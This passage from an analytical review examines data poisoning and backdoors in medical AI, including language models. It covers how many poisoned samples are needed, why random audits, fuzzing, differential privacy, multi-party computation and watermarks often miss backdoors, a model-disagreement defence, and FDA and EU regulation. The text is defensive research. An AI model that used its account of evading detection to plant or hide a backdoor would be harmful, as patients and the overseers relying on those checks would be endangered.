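Abtahi and colleagues selected 41 studies from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, whatever the size of the dataset. They combine this with several other claims that have weaker support:

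| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 samples are enough, usually with at least 60% success | Laboratory experiments by others, mostly without medical data |
| Eight attacks on hospitals, transplant networks and vendors | Hypothetical scenarios |
| Discovery takes 6 to 12 months, or 3 to 5 years for organ allocation | Expert judgement |
| Comparing several different models would reveal poisoning | A proposal that nobody has tested in clinical use |

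They acknowledge most of these limits. They rate their confidence as medium in five scenarios and low in three. None is rated high, which would require direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

The first claim also deserves caution, because some of the studies cited for it don't match it. The table of evidence lists language models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, the same range that Souly and colleagues tested, but cites a 2023 study of instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues discuss that study and another from the table, and say that neither tested how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Studies like these can show that a small number of samples worked once, but not that the same number would work in a dataset a hundred times larger.

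The evidence for images is weaker still. Abtahi and colleagues cite BadNets for the claim that 200 to 400 poisoned images are enough whether the training set contains 10,000 images or a million. The BadNets experiments, from 2017, used training sets much smaller than a million images, and poisoning 10 per cent of the digit images meant poisoning about 6,000. For vision transformers, the table cites a 2018 paper, which appeared two years before researchers introduced that design. The table also points to further references in a supplement, which may support some of the figures.

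Abtahi and colleagues use repetition to explain why clean data would not dilute the effect of poisoned samples. If a model passes through its training data three to five times, 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures. But the model also trains on every clean sample three to five times, so repetition alone cannot explain the lack of dilution. Souly and colleagues' suggestion about the number of separate training steps is more plausible, though they present it as a hypothesis.

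### Number or proportion in medical images

Medical imaging researchers often choose a percentage of the data to poison, such as the 10 per cent of MRI slices in Nikulins and colleagues' experiments. Converting the percentages into numbers shows a wide range:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanif and colleagues, colon tissue | 8 to 14 of 288 | 2.8–5% | 99.9% |
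| Tamang, small chest X-rays | 47 of 4,708 | 1% | 98.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, purple sunglasses | 57 of about 600,000 | Under 0.01% | About 90% |
| Nikulins and colleagues, pen marks | 335 of 6,700 | 5% | 96% |
| Tamang, photographs | 500 of 50,000 | 1% | 91.7% |

Hanif and colleagues describe 8 poisoned images out of 288 as 5 per cent, but the proportion is 2.8 per cent. Five per cent would be about 14 images.

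No single number of poisoned examples works for every attack. Souly and colleagues found that the number needed stayed nearly constant across model and dataset sizes when they kept the behaviour and the type of poison the same. Changing the trigger alone can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues found that the same number of images worked well for purple sunglasses but badly for black-framed glasses.

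The attacker's access also matters. In Hanif and colleagues' study, the attacker trains the prompt and designs the noise to suit the model, which probably explains why so few images are enough. A hospital technician who can only upload altered scans can do neither.

Another result from Hanif and colleagues gives some support to the idea that the number of poisoned images matters more than their proportion. Their attack succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time with two training images per class, or 18 in total, and 99.9 per cent of the time with 32 per class. If the poisoning rate stayed at 5 per cent, the number of poisoned images rose from about one to about 14 while their proportion stayed the same. However, the number of clean images also rose, and a prompt trained on only 18 images may not learn much.

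None of the medical experiments described so far held the number of poisoned images constant while adding clean ones. A direct test would put the same 250 poisoned X-rays into training sets of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 images, with the same trigger and several random seeds. A second set of runs would hold the poisoned share constant. If the attack worked equally well at all three sizes in the first set, hospitals could not rely on larger datasets to dilute it. Manoj and Blum's theory suggests this outcome, but it assumes perfect labels and training.

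The answer would change how a company looks for poisoned images, because random checks are less likely to find a fixed number of them in a larger dataset. Suppose 200 altered X-rays are enough to plant a backdoor whether the company has 35,000 images or 350,000. A reviewer who opens 1,000 at random has a 99.7 per cent chance of seeing at least one altered image in the smaller set, but only about a 44 per cent chance in the larger one.

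The company could respond by checking each contributor's data separately. In an example from Abtahi and colleagues, one of 50 hospitals supplies 250 poisoned samples along with about 20,000 clean ones. The poisoned samples make up only 0.025 per cent of the pooled data, but more than 1 per cent of that hospital's contribution.

### Using disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues propose a defence called MEDLEY, which compares a model with its predecessors and with models from other vendors or with different designs. It preserves the models' disagreements instead of averaging their outputs. Staff first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients.

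Suppose a department takes 6,000 X-rays a month and two vendors' models normally disagree on 4 per cent of them, or 240. An update then gives one model a backdoor that makes it miss pneumonia in a group accounting for 5 per cent of patients. Of that group's 300 X-rays, 60 show pneumonia. Disagreements within the group rise from about 12 to about 70, but the overall rate rises only from 4 to 5 per cent. The department would see a clear warning only if it counted that group's disagreements separately.

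A backdoor that an attacker uses on one patient at a time leaves no such pattern. To find it, a radiologist would have to review every disagreement, and Abtahi and colleagues look for patterns to avoid that workload. They also say nobody yet knows how many false alarms the method would raise or how much computing power it would need.

Like an independent rebuild, comparing models works only if they don't share the compromised part. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs and data are unlikely to share a weakness, but Khan and colleagues found that a prompt infected on MedCLIP worked almost as well on BioMedCLIP. If two vendors downloaded the same infected prompt, their products could make the same mistake. A hospital choosing models to compare would therefore need to ask each vendor which pretrained models and prompts it started from.

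## What regulators ask of manufacturers, 2025 to 2026

A manufacturer that sells AI devices in the United States may have to tell the FDA, as well as its customers, where a pretrained model came from. In its draft guidance of January 2025, the agency asks which dataset the model was trained on and how the manufacturer obtained the model. The draft's cybersecurity section covers data poisoning, backdoors and deliberate overfitting, but the tests and controls it suggests work much better against some of these attacks than others.

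### Seven example risks

The FDA does not sort its examples by when an attack happens, but the last column of this table does:

| Risk | What an attacker might do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Insert fake or altered data | Training |
| Model inversion or stealing | Use forged data to infer details of a model or copy it | Mostly after release |
| Model evasion | Alter an input so that the model misclassifies it | After release |
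| Data leakage | Exploit a weakness to reach training data or patients' inputs | Either |
| Overfitting | Make the model overfit on purpose | Training |
| Model bias | Manipulate training data, plant a backdoor or exploit a biased pretrained model | Mostly training |
| Performance drift | Gradually shift the data so that the model gets worse | Mostly after release |

The FDA's one-sentence entry on overfitting warns that attackers could deliberately overfit a model and so expose it to adversarial attacks, because it would struggle to adapt to "modified patient data". The entry doesn't mention that an overfitted model can also fail on ordinary new patients without any further attack, or that overfitting can be used to carry records out of a data lake. The entry on data leakage is closer to describing this kind of theft, but it refers to someone exploiting a vulnerability, whereas a data-lake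 thief may have permission to export the model.

The FDA discusses backdoors under model bias, saying that attackers could "embed backdoors during training to later trigger biased behaviors". Manufacturers usually look for bias by comparing groups of patients, and the FDA recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, among other things. These comparisons can expose a backdoor if its trigger is one of those characteristics.

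Suppose the pneumonia classifier's test set includes 3,300 patients with pneumonia, 150 of them X-rayed on one make of portable machine. A model without a backdoor detects 90 per cent of cases in every group. A model with a backdoor triggered by that machine's markings detects only 10 per cent of those 150 cases, but still detects 90 per cent of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 86.4 per cent, which could pass for ordinary underperformance, but breaking the results down by machine makes the failure obvious. The same analysis would miss a backdoor triggered by a bright square that appears in none of the test images.

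### The two minimum tests

The FDA wants manufacturers to explain how their cybersecurity testing suits the model's risks, and names two tests as a minimum. In malformed input testing, or fuzzing, testers send the software damaged or unexpected data, such as an image file that stops halfway through, to see whether it crashes or behaves unsafely. In penetration testing, they try to break in as an attacker would.

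Fuzzing could find flaws in the code that opens medical images, but an X-ray with a bright square is a perfectly valid file, and the backdoored model returns a normal-looking score. Random images are also very unlikely to contain the trigger. If a backdoor needs nine particular pixels to have a brightness of at least 250 on a scale of 0 to 255, the chance that one random image has them is

$$\left(\frac{6}{256}\right)^9\approx 2\times10^{-15}$$

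Even a million random images would have only about a one in 500 million chance of including it.

A penetration test could reveal how an intruder might reach the training data or replace a checkpoint, but only if the testers attack the training environment as well as the finished device. The cybersecurity section doesn't specify this. The test would also reveal little about what an insider who already has permission to add scans could do, and it doesn't look for a backdoor in the weights.

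### Differential privacy and a group of poisoned records

The FDA suggests several controls against data poisoning: checking and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, using hashes and applying adversarial training. Adversarial training protects against small changes to an image, so it is not guaranteed to stop false labels or a visible square used as a backdoor trigger.

For forged data that causes overfitting or bias, the suggestions include differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one record. A training method $M$ satisfies the standard definition if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

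$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

For example, $S$ could be all the models that classify a pneumonia X-ray as clear when it contains the bright square. Developers usually meet the condition by limiting each record's influence on each training step and adding random noise. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise.

With $\varepsilon=1$, altering one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e$, or about 2.7. An attacker who alters five records can repeat that step five times, and the factors multiply:

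$$\Pr[M(D_5)\in S]\;\le\;e^{5\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_0)\in S],\qquad e^5\approx148$$

Here $D_0$ is the original training set and $D_5$ is the one with five altered records. The next table assumes that training on the original data would produce a model with this behaviour once in 1,000 runs.

| Records altered, with $\varepsilon=1$ | Largest possible factor | Upper limit on the chance of the behaviour |
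|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 7 | 1,097 | No useful limit |
| 200 | About $7\times10^{86}$ | No useful limit |

These are upper limits, and noise may weaken a real attack far more than is guaranteed. But to keep the factor at 2.7 for 200 poisoned X-rays, a company would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, and the noise this requires would probably make the classifier useless. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they handle the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

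Differential privacy is better at limiting what a model reveals about one patient. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient was in the training set. With $\varepsilon=1$, the attacker cannot justify raising that estimate above $e/(1+e)$, or about 73 per cent, by studying the model. The guarantee holds only if the training code limits each record's influence and adds the noise. A thief who supplies training code written to store scans in the model would leave those steps out.

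### Joint computation on hidden data

The FDA also suggests secure multi-party computation, which lets several hospitals train a model without revealing their data to each other. This protects confidentiality but does not check the data the hospitals enter.

In a simplified example, two hospitals each have one patient with pneumonia and want to add up their cases without disclosing them. Each hospital labels its patient 1 for pneumonia or 0 for clear, splits the label into two numbers that add up to it, and sends one number to each of two servers. A dishonest technician at the second hospital enters 0 instead of 1.

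| | Label entered | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 1 | 37 | −36 |
| Second hospital | 0, though the patient has pneumonia | 52 | −52 |
| Total | 1 | 89 | −88 |

The servers correctly add 89 and −88 to get 1, but the true answer is 2. Neither server can detect the false label, because 52 and −52 look as random as the other pair.

Stronger versions of joint computation can stop a participant from breaking the agreed procedure, but they can't stop one from entering false labels at the start, because the procedure allows any input. The hospitals would need to check the data before it enters the computation. The FDA lists data authentication as a separate suggestion, so a manufacturer shouldn't treat joint computation as a replacement for it.

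### Why a watermark proves only ownership

The FDA's list of measures against forged data also includes watermarking, although the FDA describes it as a way to prove ownership. *StealthMark* shows how a backdoor can serve as this kind of watermark in a model that outlines organs or disease.

A model that outlines an organ in an image gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the organ, and the software draws the outline around pixels above a threshold, such as 0.5. Training normally pushes background pixels towards 0. In the main StealthMark experiments, training pushed them towards 0.05 instead whenever the image contained a trigger. Both values are below the threshold, so the outline should not change. An owner who suspects another company of stealing the model submits triggered images to that company's model, and a simple classifier checks for the raised probabilities. The software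 then turns a positive result into a QR code, which makes the claim easier to present.

An ordinary backdoor watermark makes a model give a wrong answer when the trigger appears in an image, which is risky in medicine because scans can naturally contain similar patches, text or black edges. In one experiment on eye photographs with a patch as the trigger, an ordinary backdoor watermark reduced a model's Dice score from 60.7 to 48.3 per cent, while StealthMark reduced it only to 60.3. StealthMark had a larger effect on another model, whose score fell from 90.8 to 87.3 per cent with a text trigger on heart scans.

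Verification was also uneven. On the heart scans, the watermark in one network was detected in 97 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the trigger. On colonoscopy images, the rate for another network was only 50 to 61 per cent, which was probably little better than guessing because half the images had triggers. According to the abstract, rates for the SAM model were above 95 per cent across the datasets, but with a black edge as the trigger the rate was only 86.0 per cent on eye photographs and 76.7 per cent on colonoscopy images. The method also fails if a service returns only the final outline, without the probabilities.

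StealthMark states explicitly that it does not aim to defend against tampering. If the company's own training data contains 200 poisoned scans, the model can carry both the backdoor and a valid watermark. A good watermark should also survive a thief's attempts to remove it by fine-tuning the model or deleting neurons, so it would probably survive an attacker's small change to the weights, whereas a hash would reveal that change.

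### Protected test data and outside hospitals

The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they keep test data sequestered, meaning out of the development team's reach, and to justify their external validation. These requests address different problems:

| Compromise | Sequestered test data | Test data from other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Training for too long | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Stripes added to the images before the split | Misses it, because the test images have stripes too | Exposes it |
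| Test images altered to suit a bad model | Prevents it, if the attacker never had access | Misses it, if the attacker can alter those images too |
| Bright-square backdoor | Misses it | Misses it |
| Patient records stored in the weights | Misses it | Misses it |

Both requests are therefore useful mainly against sabotage that makes a model worse on new patients.

In the draft, the FDA also asks manufacturers to describe a model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one, including the training settings, the loss function and graphs of how the loss changed. This could help investigators after an attack, because an independent team could use the description to rebuild the model. Repeating the training exactly would also require the random seed and the order of the images, which the FDA's list doesn't include.

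### Binding duties and advice

Section 524B of the US device law is binding, but it applies only to "cyber devices", which include many AI devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gives the definition as a device that can connect to the internet, has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, and includes software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised.

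Manufacturers of these devices must maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release. It is unclear from the wording whether a "related system" includes the computers used for training. The FDA seems to take a broad view, since it says its AI cybersecurity advice, including the part on data poisoning, should help manufacturers meet their obligations under section 524B. Section 524B doesn't cover devices that can't connect to the internet, even though a backdoor in their models would work just as well.

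The Congressional Research Service says that the FDA issued final guidance on device cybersecurity in February 2026, partly to address section 524B. Although final, the guidance is not law, and manufacturers can use another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

AAMI CR515:2025, a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, deals specifically with machine learning. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by lawyers who advise manufacturers, says the report describes 15 types of threat. These include poisoning data or models, sometimes to introduce backdoors, and attacking through compromised machine-learning libraries or other third-party components. These categories fit backdoors better than the FDA's heading of model bias. The FDA has recognised the report, but manufacturers don't have to follow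 it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law and mentions these attacks directly. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to take appropriate measures against attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. It also covers attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article did not yet apply to medical devices in 2026.

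| Document | Legal force | Does it mention poisoned training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding for cyber devices | Not in the duties described above |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Advice | Covers device cybersecurity in general |
| FDA draft on AI devices, January 2025 | Draft advice | Yes |
| AAMI CR515:2025 | Voluntary | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but not yet for medical devices | Yes |

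Most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices the FDA has authorised went through 510(k), a process in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. During these reviews, the FDA generally doesn't check compliance with its quality-system rules and usually doesn't require a plan for monitoring performance after release. Continuous monitoring, which the FDA suggests as one defence against forged data, is therefore often optional at this stage.

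A manufacturer may also agree with the FDA on a plan for certain changes to a device, then make those changes without a new submission. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025. If a plan allows retraining on new scans, each round gives an attacker another chance to poison the data, so the manufacturer would need to repeat its data checks every time.

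### The draft's status and its influence on reviews

*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list from the FDA's device centre, placed the draft on the lower-priority "B-list". The centre publishes B-list documents as resources permit, according to the accompanying web page, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. On 1 October 2026, the FDA moved the draft to its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. No final version seems to have appeared by late November.

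The FDA doesn't always publish the guidance it gives top priority. In fiscal 2025, its device centre published ten documents from its A-list and abandoned four others. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, which covers policy changes at the start of 2026, says that Commissioner Makary also planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's software or digital health guidance, without specifying which documents.

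Manufacturers' objections may also affect the final version. *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, a blog post by the insurer Medmarc, reports that the FDA had received 48 submissions when comments closed in April 2025. Some commenters questioned whether the guidance should cover every kind of AI or only advanced types. The objection has some merit for training-time attacks, since a formula that doctors wrote by hand has no training data to poison. But even a simple model can be poisoned if it learned its weights from patient records, as the attacks on intensive care models showed.

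The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", but its subjects already come up in reviews. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA cybersecurity questions specific to AI devices, including questions about data management, data poisoning and access to personal data. Some of these questions are about products that don't connect to the internet and have only a USB port, or products for which the FDA had not previously requested cybersecurity documents. The firm gives no figures, and it has a reason to emphasise such changes because it sells regulatory advice. If its account is right, a manufacturer that prepared only for section 524B could face questions it can't answer from its existing records.

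Those questions may be harder to answer for products built on large language models. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper, not guidance, that the FDA's device centre published in August 2026. The centre recognises that many such devices use other companies' models and that manufacturers may know little about the training data. A manufacturer in that position could not fully answer the draft's question about pretraining data.

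The centre is considering an assessment inspired by how doctors train and qualify. A device would first be tested on clinical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to handle new situations, and the manufacturer would then confirm its performance under real or realistic clinical conditions. This avoids having to test every input, which is impossible, but like other tests that don't include the trigger, it could miss a backdoor.
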